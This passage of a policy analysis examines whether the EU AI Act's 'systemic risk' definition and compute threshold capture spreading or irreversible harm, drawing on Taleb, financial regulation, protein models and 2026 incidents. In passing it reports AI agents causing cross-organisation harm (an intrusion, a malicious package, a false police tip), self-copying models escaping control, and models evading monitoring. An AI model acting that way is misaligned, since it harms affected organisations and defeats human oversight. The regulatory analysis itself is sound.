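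The same example partly supports the Act. People tend to choose the most capable models for the widest range of tasks, so a rule aimed at the most advanced models will often catch the most widely used ones. Hacker and colleagues make a similar point about discrimination. They think wider use makes bias in advanced models more damaging.

In proposing to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of who has additional duties, they also concede that a legislator may have good practical reasons to regulate only some of the models that pose such a risk. Showing that a small model can cause a cascade therefore does not show that its developer should have the same duties as OpenAI or Google. A critic also has to show that some other rule would direct the regulator's effort better.

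A threshold could instead be based on dependence, such as the number of banks or hospitals that use a model. The Act already has a rough version of this, since the Commission must consider a model's reach among businesses when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. But a hospital may not know which model is inside the software it buys, and a regulator can count users only after a model is on sale. A threshold based on dependence would measure possible cascades better than one based on compute, but it would usually take effect later.

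### Designating firms or regulating activities

US financial regulators have argued for more than a decade about whether to impose stricter rules on particular firms or on risky activities, whichever firm carries them out. The decision belongs partly to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which is chaired by the Treasury Secretary and includes the heads of the federal financial regulators. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's, the council can place a nonbank firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For activities, it can generally only recommend rules to other agencies or to Congress.

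The council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. By October 2018 all four designations had ended. GE Capital sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 percent, which is the kind of change designation should encourage. MetLife won in court, where a judge found its designation arbitrary and capricious. The council released Prudential even though the company's total assets had grown since its designation. The Federal Reserve never completed the stricter rules for such firms, so none of the four had to follow them.

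In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the Financial Stability Oversight Council adopted guidance that it would designate a firm only if rules on activities could not deal with the risk, and only after comparing costs with benefits and estimating how likely the firm was to get into serious difficulty. Under the Biden administration, the council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed these conditions and let the choice of method depend on the risk.

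The council has since moved back towards its 2019 position. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose guidance that would restore the priority for activities and the cost-benefit comparison. Firms would also get a chance to reduce their risks before designation, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. Americans for Financial Reform objects in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) that the change would erode the council's authority over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms. The council was still working on a final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

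Neither firm-by-firm designation nor the activity-based approach has had a fair test. The Congressional Research Service finds no public record that the council has begun considering a new firm since 2014, and reports that regulators have adopted almost no activity-based rules on systemic risk since 2019. It suggests that firm-by-firm designation may have been politically unsustainable, partly because four companies could plausibly complain that the council had singled them out. A weakness of the activity-based approach was that the council could not make the necessary rules itself.

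The AI Act partly avoids both problems. A model crosses the compute threshold without a vote, so its developer cannot easily complain of being singled out, and the rules for high-risk uses are binding. In the US, large banks likewise come under stricter supervision automatically. But the Congressional Research Service warns that a simple limit on assets would mean different things in different industries. A bank and an insurer of the same size may have very different links to the rest of the system, and two AI models trained with the same compute may too.

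The council's most durable designations are of organisations that connect other firms. In 2012 it designated eight financial market utilities, which process payments and settle trades between other firms, and all eight remain designated. One criterion was how much they depended on similar systems. This gives the structural view some support, because regulators could identify the points through which many firms' transactions pass and keep them under stricter rules. But the utilities also had less reason to resist designation, because they kept their existing regulators and gained access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. A company whose AI model many banks relied on would take on the duties without any such benefit, unless legislators created one.

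### Common ground with Taleb, and recoverable harm

Taleb and colleagues also attribute large disasters to contagion and interdependence. The ten employers who share one hiring model resemble the hundred towns whose fires have a single cause. In both examples, the shared cause leaves the average harm unchanged but makes the worst outcome far more likely. Neither Taleb nor Hacker and colleagues would accept that inspecting the parts separately proves the whole is safe.

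However, the structural view also counts harm from which a system can recover. The 2008 crisis is a central case of systemic risk in finance, although it was not ruin. For Hacker and colleagues, the harm may be irreversible but need not be. One of their main examples is the flood of sexualised images that X was able to reduce within days, even though it could not recall the copies people had already saved.

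When a system can recover, regulators can weigh a connection's benefits against its risks and make a cascade less likely without forbidding the connection. If each bank in the earlier example had held €6 million of capital, B would have survived the €5 million loss from A's failure, and the cascade would have stopped there. A hospital that relies on an AI model can similarly keep a second model or a manual procedure ready. A one-day nationwide payment failure could be systemic under Kaufman and Scott's definition, but Taleb and colleagues would leave it to ordinary risk management because they reserve their stricter rule for ruin.

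## Does the Act's definition cover unbounded harm?

The Act sets no upper limit on the harm that can count as a systemic risk, so its definition can include ruin. However, it does not treat ruin as a separate kind of harm. Article 3(65) sets three conditions, which concern advanced capabilities, market impact and spread across the value chain. A risk can meet all three whether or not the damage can be repaired.

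| | The Act's definition | Ruin-based precaution |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | The impact of a model's most advanced capabilities | Harm from any source |
| Through what | The value chain | Any links in a connected system |
| How far | Far enough to have a significant impact on the Union market | Across a society or the planet |
| Whether it can be reversed | Not a condition | It must be irreversible |
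| Whether probability counts | Yes, together with severity | Any genuine chance of ruin is decisive |

### Spread through products and spread between victims

Suppose a model has a fault that makes it reveal passwords, and a thousand companies have built products on it, each with ten thousand users. The fault can reach at most ten million people. A stolen password does not spread the fault to other products, and correcting the model removes the fault from every product that runs on the developer's computers.

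Suppose someone uses the same model to write a computer worm, and each infected machine infects two more. If the worm starts on one machine, it infects more than eight million in the twenty-third round alone. Correcting the model does not stop the worm. Hacker and colleagues use "vertical" for spread through products and "horizontal" for spread among users, and they associate the Act's definition with vertical spread.

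Read literally, the condition about the value chain doesn't fit the worst cases well. An attacker needs only one copy of a model to get help designing a virus, which then passes between people who may never have used AI. But the legislators plainly had weapons in mind, so a reading that excluded weapons would make little sense. The condition works better if it refers to the dangerous ability spreading through the value chain. Each product built on the model can give that ability to more people, any of whom could then cause harm that spreads by other means.

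On this reading, the definition covers contagious harm but does not distinguish it from other harm. A model that helps people make a poison meets the condition as easily as one that helps them make a contagious virus. The poison harms only people who come into contact with it, while the virus could spread to almost anyone. Taleb and colleagues would put the two in different quadrants.

### The size of harm in recital 110

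*Recital 110* of the Act lists examples of systemic risk. The last is a chain reaction that could harm up to "an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. Losing a city would be a catastrophe, but the rest of the world would survive, so under Taleb's theory the harm is local unless it could spread further.

One argument for a bounded reading is that one of the Act's examples stops at harm to a city, which would be odd if the legislators had been thinking about the end of civilisation. Most of the other examples are also harms from which societies recover, such as major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and the spread of false or discriminatory content. The definition is also about effects on a market.

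The rest of the recital supports an open reading. Its list begins with "include, but are not limited to", and the reference to a city limits only one item. The recital also mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models, and it sets no limit on the harm they could cause. The binding definition refers to effects on "society as a whole", and a recital can help interpret a binding provision but cannot narrow it. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm and gives biological weapons and loss of control as examples.

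Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, has said that many of the Act's most important provisions on such models have more than one reasonable interpretation. But here the reading that includes unbounded harm is much stronger, because it would be absurd for the law to cover a biological attack that killed the population of a city but not one that killed the population of a continent.

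The definition sets a lower limit, but a vague one. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who criticises the definition for using both "high-impact" and "significant impact". "High-impact" describes what a model can do, which the compute threshold roughly measures. "Significant impact" describes the effect on the market, but the definition does not specify how large that effect must be.

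### How probability counts

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a very unlikely disaster can rank alongside a likely accident. Suppose one technology has a one in ten million chance each year of killing all eight billion people, and another is certain to kill 800 people each year. Multiplying probability by severity gives 800 expected deaths a year for both. Taleb and colleagues would reject this comparison because humanity can recover from losing 800 people a year but not from extinction.

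The Act does not require anyone to multiply probability by severity. Its word "combination" is loose, so a regulator could give extra weight to losses that would be permanent. Companies have similar freedom under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in a copy hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives three examples of how to express a risk. A company can use a single label such as "critical", a grid with entries such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

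None of these formats separates ruin from a large but recoverable loss. If the top row of a grid is "high", an accident that kills ten thousand people and one that kills everyone can end up in the same box. A figure in euros doesn't separate them properly either, since nobody would be left to compensate after the second accident. A company could add a row for irreversible harm, but the Code does not require one.

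The Code also includes a recital on the precautionary principle, in which signatories recognise that precaution is important when the data are too poor for a complete assessment, and that they should therefore consider current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. This encourages companies to think about dangers that have not yet appeared, but it is much weaker than ruin-based precaution because it does not require near-certainty about safety.

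### Irreversibility in the Code of Practice

Appendix 1 of the Code sets out how companies that sign it identify systemic risks. They start with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include concentration of power and damage to critical infrastructure or non-human welfare. The companies then consider the nature of each risk and its possible sources, which can be a model's abilities, its tendencies or the circumstances of its release.

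Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Six others only contribute to the assessment:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities.
- The risk increases with the model's reach.
- The harm can happen quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- The harm can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks.
- The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse.
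- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Some of these, such as chain reactions and irreversibility, are central to Taleb's account of ruin. But a risk doesn't need any of the six to be systemic, and the Code gives them no weights. A harm is a systemic risk only if it meets the three essential conditions, so a permanent harm can fall outside the definition while one that engineers could repair in a week falls within it.

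The wording also covers both permanent harm and harm that would take extraordinary effort, money or time to repair. A polluted river that needs thirty years of cleaning and an extinct species would both qualify, but in Taleb's theory only the extinction is ruin.

The legislators did make irreversibility a condition elsewhere in the Act. In the European Commission's online text of Article 3, one type of serious incident is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Adding "irreversible" to the definition of systemic risk would have excluded most of the harms in recital 110, including a temporary breakdown of a critical sector.

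Apart from this general process, signatories must always assess four specified risks, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as a mandatory floor:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model could make attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people could become unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it copies or improves itself.
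- **Cyber offence:** a model could enable sophisticated, large-scale attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The list resulted from a compromise. Hacker and colleagues report that negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or to give equal weight to harms that already affect people, such as discrimination. They object that fundamental rights are almost absent from the four specified risks, although companies may still identify risks to those rights through the general process. The Code is therefore closer to Taleb's concerns than the Act's definition is, but it achieves this by naming particular dangers. A new route to ruin outside the four categories would have to pass the general test, in which irreversibility is optional.

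The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic" in yet another way, for the effects of widespread deployment across society and the economy, and has separate categories for misuse and malfunctions. The categories can overlap, but an engineered pandemic would mainly be misuse, and a model that escaped human control would mainly be a malfunction. These are the two clearest candidates for ruin in the Code's list, and neither would primarily be a systemic risk under this classification.

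### Five scenarios under both tests

The table assumes that the model in each scenario is general-purpose, among the most advanced, and on sale in the EU.

| Scenario | Systemic risk under the Act? | Does ruin-based precaution apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory hiring at scale | Arguable | No |
| A day-long outage of a widely used model | Doubtful | No |
| Election manipulation | Yes | Usually not |
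| An AI-assisted engineered pandemic | Yes | Yes |
| A model that copies itself beyond recall | Yes | Probably |

Hacker and colleagues argue that discriminatory hiring qualifies as a systemic risk under the Act. The effect on the market is fairly easy to show, because biased software keeps employers from hiring the best candidates. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to advanced models. They cite evidence that further training can reduce open bias in larger models, but also evidence that hidden bias increases with size in some model families. They therefore rely partly on the wider use of advanced models and the greater trust people place in them.

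That argument has a weakness, since an older model with as many users might do just as much harm. The Code gives the conclusion some support by including discrimination among the risks companies should consider. In Taleb's theory, this harm would not count as ruin for society, because employers can replace the software and society survives, even though some applicants may never recover the careers they lost.

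An outage fits the condition about the value chain better than any other scenario, because every product that depends on the model stops working at once. It may still fail the condition about advanced capabilities, because a less capable model with the same customers would cause the same disruption if its servers went down. On the structural view, dependence is what makes a risk systemic, and under recital 110 systemic risk increases with a model's reach, but Article 3(65) also requires a connection with high-impact capabilities. The outage is over the next day, so it is not ruin even if some of the people it harmed never recover.

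Election manipulation falls under one of the four specified risks, so signatories have to assess it. The harm is usually recoverable, because a court can annul a result and voters can choose differently next time. It could become irreversible if the winner abolished elections and used AI to make opposition impossible. Taleb and colleagues don't specify how likely such an outcome must be before ruin-based precaution applies, so a regulator would have to decide.

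An engineered pandemic fits both the Act's definition of systemic risk and Taleb's concept of ruin. The Code names biological attacks, and an advanced model that gave attackers much more help than older ones would meet the condition about capabilities. The harm would multiply and spread across borders through travel. Europe recovered from the Black Death, so not every pandemic is ruin. But Taleb and colleagues point out that natural selection works against very lethal diseases, because their victims tend to die before infecting others. A laboratory pathogen would not have gone through that process, so past epidemics are a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

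A model that made copies of itself that nobody could find or delete would be a loss of control under the Code, but it is less certainly a case of ruin. If the copies only sent junk mail, they would be a permanent nuisance but would not destroy society or any irreplaceable part of it. However, Taleb and colleagues wanted precaution for modified crops because the crops can breed with wild plants, nobody can then separate the two, and the eventual effects are unknown. The same reasoning applies to these copies. It also fits Taleb's remark in 2024 that he wanted to know when AI started multiplying.

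For advanced general-purpose models on the EU market, the Act's definition of systemic risk therefore covers the main routes to ruin, along with many far smaller harms. For AI as a whole, the Act's category and Taleb's only partly overlap. Some models that could contribute to ruin are outside the Act's class, as are some places where ruin could begin.

### Routes to ruin that the Act would miss

One gap concerns dangerous abilities that are no longer new. Suppose the best models one year can give a novice decisive help with making a pandemic virus, and two years later dozens of ordinary models can do the same. The newest models are then not much more dangerous in this respect than the ordinary ones. Under the reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues think fits the law best, the risk may no longer count as systemic, even though more people than ever have the means to cause a pandemic.

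One reason to concentrate on what is new is that strict duties on a model may prevent little harm if anyone can already download another model with the same dangerous ability. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. That limit makes less sense for ruin than for dangers to which society can adapt, because having many sources of a lethal technology does not protect anyone from it.

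The Commission's power to designate less advanced models is a partial remedy. In its questions and answers, the Commission acknowledges that such models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and the provider could still object that the model lacked high-impact capabilities.

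The Act's definition is harder to apply to specialised models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to develop vaccines and treatments. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation.

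This is a judgement about what the model might do, not a measurement of how much it helps an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill. But even if a later model made the danger undeniable, the legal problem would remain, because only general-purpose models can be classified as posing systemic risk.

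The Commission treats the ability to generate human language as the main sign of generality, and ESM3 lacks it. Qureshi and colleagues find some support for counting ESM3 as general-purpose in another recital, which says that models with at least a billion parameters and large training datasets should count as general. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. The criteria for designation also mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission's guidelines give a model of physical systems as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

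The smallest version, which anyone can download, may also be below the Commission's lower compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as about 10^24 FLOP. The usual estimate for its 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens is about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so their figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

The Act's geographic scope leaves another gap. Its duties on general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. These duties can cover work done before the launch, since providers must address systemic risks that arise during development. But if a company outside the EU trains a model that it never offers there, and uses it only in its own offices abroad, the Act probably gives the Commission no power over the model. A virus designed with that model could reach Europe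 within days. The harm would have a significant impact on the Union market, but European regulators would have had no earlier chance to examine the model.

Ruin could also be confined to a society outside Europe. For example, if the government of a small, isolated country used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, the harm to its people might be permanent. Taleb and colleagues are concerned with ruin for a society as well as for the planet, so their rule could apply if the same methods were likely to spread across that whole society. Under the Act, the harm would count as a systemic risk only if it also had a significant impact on the Union market, and harm in a country that hardly trades with Europe might have no such impact.

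## Does training compute indicate which models could cause spreading harm?

Training compute can indicate which models could cause spreading harm only if more compute makes models more capable, more capable models are more dangerous, and the danger is of a kind that spreads. The evidence that compute raises capability is strong, though the relationship has been weakening. The evidence that general capability brings dangerous abilities is mixed, and there is almost no evidence linking compute to how far harm would spread.

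### From compute to capability

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. They proposed it as a filter to help regulators decide where to look, not as a measure of danger. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, developed this argument in an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They cite scaling laws, the finding that models improve in a regular way as training compute increases. Developers have also tended to use the efficiency gains from better algorithms to train larger models, so the largest training runs have usually produced the most capable models.

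Compute is also hard to hide. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and cloud companies keep records of their customers' workloads. A regulator could compare an estimate of compute based on the hardware with one based on parameters and data, and investigate if they differed widely. But Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators could verify every run without new legal powers or international agreements. The public can check even less, because developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

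Because of this secrecy, the research group Epoch AI had to estimate some models' compute from benchmark scores when it counted the models above the compute threshold. It tested the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Compute and capability were therefore related closely enough to distinguish a small model from a giant one, but not to distinguish two models near the threshold. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to reasoning models, for which the relationship may be different.

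Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above the threshold and could not rule out another 22. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the total is probably higher now. Only two of the 33, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, although eight had no numerical estimate. Epoch AI separately projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

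### Better algorithms, distillation and reasoning

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think the current one captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their recommendation does not represent the Commission's position.

Later evidence from Anthropic makes the advice look risky. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that advanced the frontier of capability. McCandlish was describing single training runs, and the Act also counts compute used for other work, such as generating synthetic data, so some of these models might still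 exceed 10^26 FLOP under the Act. But if a regulator raised the threshold to reduce its workload, the presumption could stop covering some of the most capable models in the world.

Distillation weakens the relationship in another way. A developer trains a small "student" model on text that a large "teacher" model has written, and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities at a much lower cost. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes five trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six:

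- **Writing the text:** 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP
- **Training the student:** 6 × 10^10 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The total, including the compute used to write the text, is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Training the teacher might have taken ten times as much.

A model can also become more useful without further training if it uses more compute on each question. Reasoning models do this by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens and 2 × 10^16 to write 100,000. The longer answer takes 200 times as much compute, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Training a model to reason well counts towards the threshold, but the compute later used to answer customers' questions does not.

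Erben and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions, and reviewing the threshold twice a year. A regulator could also set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. If the largest run were Grok-3's, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 would be above it and GPT-4o below.

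A moving threshold would keep the number of models manageable, but it would rise whenever somebody paid for a bigger training run, even as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given ability. Erben and colleagues accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's adaptation to AI are reasons to raise it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on whether regulators want early warning from the newest models or duties on every model with a certain ability. The Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities fits early warning better, but someone worried about ruin would want to cover every model with the dangerous ability.

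The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a threshold based on a single quantity departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how engineers build a product. The Act's rules for hiring software apply to any AI technique, but its presumption for general-purpose models depends on developers continuing to improve results mainly by training with more compute.

There is little sign that the compute threshold will be revised soon. The Act's scientific panel met on 23 November 2026 to plan its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among the topics.

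### From capability to danger: the case of ESM3

Language models' general and dangerous abilities have tended to grow together. A model that is better at writing software is usually better at finding flaws in it. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models have advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as they have become better at predicting text. But Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as "poorly understood". The relationship also changes as defenders adapt.

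Training compute is not a reliable indicator of potential harm for specialised scientific models. Epoch AI searched for biology models above the compute threshold and found none, although its list includes three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. This does not mean that making videos is more dangerous than designing biological agents.

The largest of the ESM3 protein-design models probably took about a tenth of the threshold compute to train, and the smallest roughly one fifteen-hundredth. Anyone can download the smallest model and run it privately, but users can reach the two larger ones only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

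A researcher can use ESM3 to screen thousands of protein variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. Qureshi and colleagues think it could also help an attacker find a protein that is more stable or that escapes a vaccine. They think ESM3 could make it easier to design an agent, learn from tests, build the agent and turn it into a weapon. An ordinary language model might supply some of the expertise that a novice lacks.

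Peppin and colleagues doubt that today's biological tools add much to real-world risk. They argued in 2025 that a tool would have to affect the whole chain of steps toward an attack to make a meaningful difference. Qureshi and colleagues reply with a mathematical model by Sandberg and Nelson, in which making several steps easier raises the chance that an attack succeeds.

A simple example illustrates both positions. If an attack has seven independent steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. If a model raises four of those chances to 80%, the attack succeeds 5.1% of the time, more than six times as often. But if one of the other three steps, such as releasing the agent, succeeds only once in ten thousand attempts, the whole attack cannot succeed more often than that, however much the model helps with the rest. The dispute is therefore about how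 hard the remaining steps are, which Qureshi and colleagues did not measure.

They also argue that ESM3 could count as general-purpose under the text of the Act. It can invent new proteins, predict their structure, find a sequence that fits a given structure and identify what a protein does, all with little retraining. Other software can build on its output. The legislators expressly mentioned lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues blame the exclusion partly on the language test in the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

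The counter-argument is that all these tasks belong to one field. If variety within a field were enough, a weather model that predicted rain, wind, storms and floods might also be general-purpose, and "general" would exclude very little. The legislators' examples of flexible models involve text, audio, images and video. Bringing protein models into the class would also burden medical research because of a danger that nobody has measured. Duties on the developer would do little about copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded, although they could affect how it releases the next version.

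The case for covering dangerous protein models is stronger than the case for calling them general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term remedy is for the Commission to designate these models, combined with revised guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take longer, but it would address the danger directly without stretching the definition of "general-purpose". Another option is to add biological models to the EU's export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, though export controls would not stop misuse inside the Union.

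Lowering the compute threshold would not be a sensible remedy, because a threshold low enough to include the downloadable version of ESM3 would also include many language models that can barely write a coherent essay.

### How quickly abilities reach open models

Dangerous abilities also spread beyond the companies that first develop them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

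The difference between the two figures is another reason not to treat general capability as a measure of danger. An open model can almost match closed models on ordinary benchmarks and still be further behind at attacking computers. Both gaps are much shorter than the time legislators need to change a law. If a closed model gains a serious ability to attack networks in January, people may be able to download a model with a similar ability by August, and nobody will be able to withdraw it.

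A leading open-weight model may itself be above the threshold, so the lag does not prove that the followers use less compute. The compute needed for an ability falls below the threshold later, as algorithms improve and developers distil the ability into smaller models. Suppose that an ability first requires 10^26 FLOP and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After about two years and one month, a developer could produce it with 10^25 FLOP. Any fixed threshold therefore covers a particular ability only temporarily.

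### Measuring how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss and perplexity are:

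loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

For example, if a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity on the same text.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted this yardstick on 30 November in a proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

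Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it measures the result of training instead of the resources used. If a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same compute, perplexity falls. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator from the evaluation group METR calls it much better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right metric. Perplexity is less useful for early warning because, before training, a developer can only forecast it.

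Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, when developers reward the model for solving problems or behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

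Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments for this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

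### What a measure of spread would have to record

None of these criteria measures how harm passes from one victim to the next. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* suggests testing generality by scoring models on cognitive abilities such as comprehension and logical reasoning. This could work better than using compute, but a protein model would probably score badly whatever it could do with a pathogen. Another external study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model.

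| Measure | Known before training? | Does it capture spread? | Does it capture reversibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as a close estimate | No | No |
| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | No | No |
| Capability tests | Only as a forecast | No | Partly, if they test whether a model can evade control |
| Reach | No | Only to direct users | No |

Reach comes closest to measuring spread, but it counts only the people who interact with a model directly, so it can miss most of the people affected. If 500 recruiters use a model to reject a million applicants, reach counts only the recruiters, and if one person uses a model to design a contagious virus, it counts only that person. Kaplan suggests testing whether models can evade monitoring. This comes closest to measuring reversibility, because people cannot easily stop a model they cannot watch.

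A measure of spreading harm would first have to record whether the harm reproduces. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. If R stays below 1, an outbreak that begins with one case produces an average total of:

1 / (1 − R)

That is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of people to infect or someone slows it. A small change that raises R from 0.9 to 1.1 can therefore matter more than a tenfold increase in training compute. R is zero for a poison that cannot pass between people, no matter how capable the model that helped make it.

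The measure would also have to compare how fast the harm spreads with how fast people can stop it. If a computer worm starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every hour, it will have infected about a thousand machines if defenders take ten hours to stop it, and about a million if they take twenty. Regulators would need to know who could stop the harm, how soon they would notice it and what they could restore afterwards. Some harm is permanent even when backups restore the data, for example if patients die while a hospital's records are unavailable.

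Finally, it would have to record how many people can use the dangerous ability, whether the developer can withdraw it, and how many institutions would fail together if the model failed. Hacker and colleagues similarly want regulators to identify and monitor the ways local failures become cascades.

These facts depend on the danger as well as the model. The same model could help one person make a poison and another make a virus, so it would need a separate assessment for each danger. The numbers would also be uncertain, since nobody can observe the R of a virus that doesn't exist yet. But experts can often tell whether a harm could reproduce before they can say how fast, and a regulator could use that answer to decide which dangers need the strictest tests.

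Such an assessment would take time and require a model to test, so regulators would still need a quick way to choose which models to assess. They can use training compute for large language models, but they would need another trigger for protein models, such as training on biological sequences.

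## Has harm from AI models stayed local?

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, harm from AI models crossed from one organisation to another, but it never started a chain in which each victim's systems attacked others. These incidents began in tests and internal use of AI agents, models that take many actions in a row without a person directing each one. Grok's images reached far more people, but through X's audience rather than from machine to machine. Experiments on hacking, laboratory work and persuasion add evidence about what models could do.

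The same four questions apply to each case: did the harm spread, through what, what stopped it, and could anyone undo it?

| Incident | Did harm spread? | Through what? | What stopped it? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | To Hugging Face and four accounts elsewhere | Exposed passwords and software flaws | Hugging Face's security team | Mostly, but not the loss of secrecy |
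| Malicious software package | To 15 systems | A public software registry | Automatic removal after about an hour | Partly |
| False police tip | No | A public web form | A spam filter | Yes |

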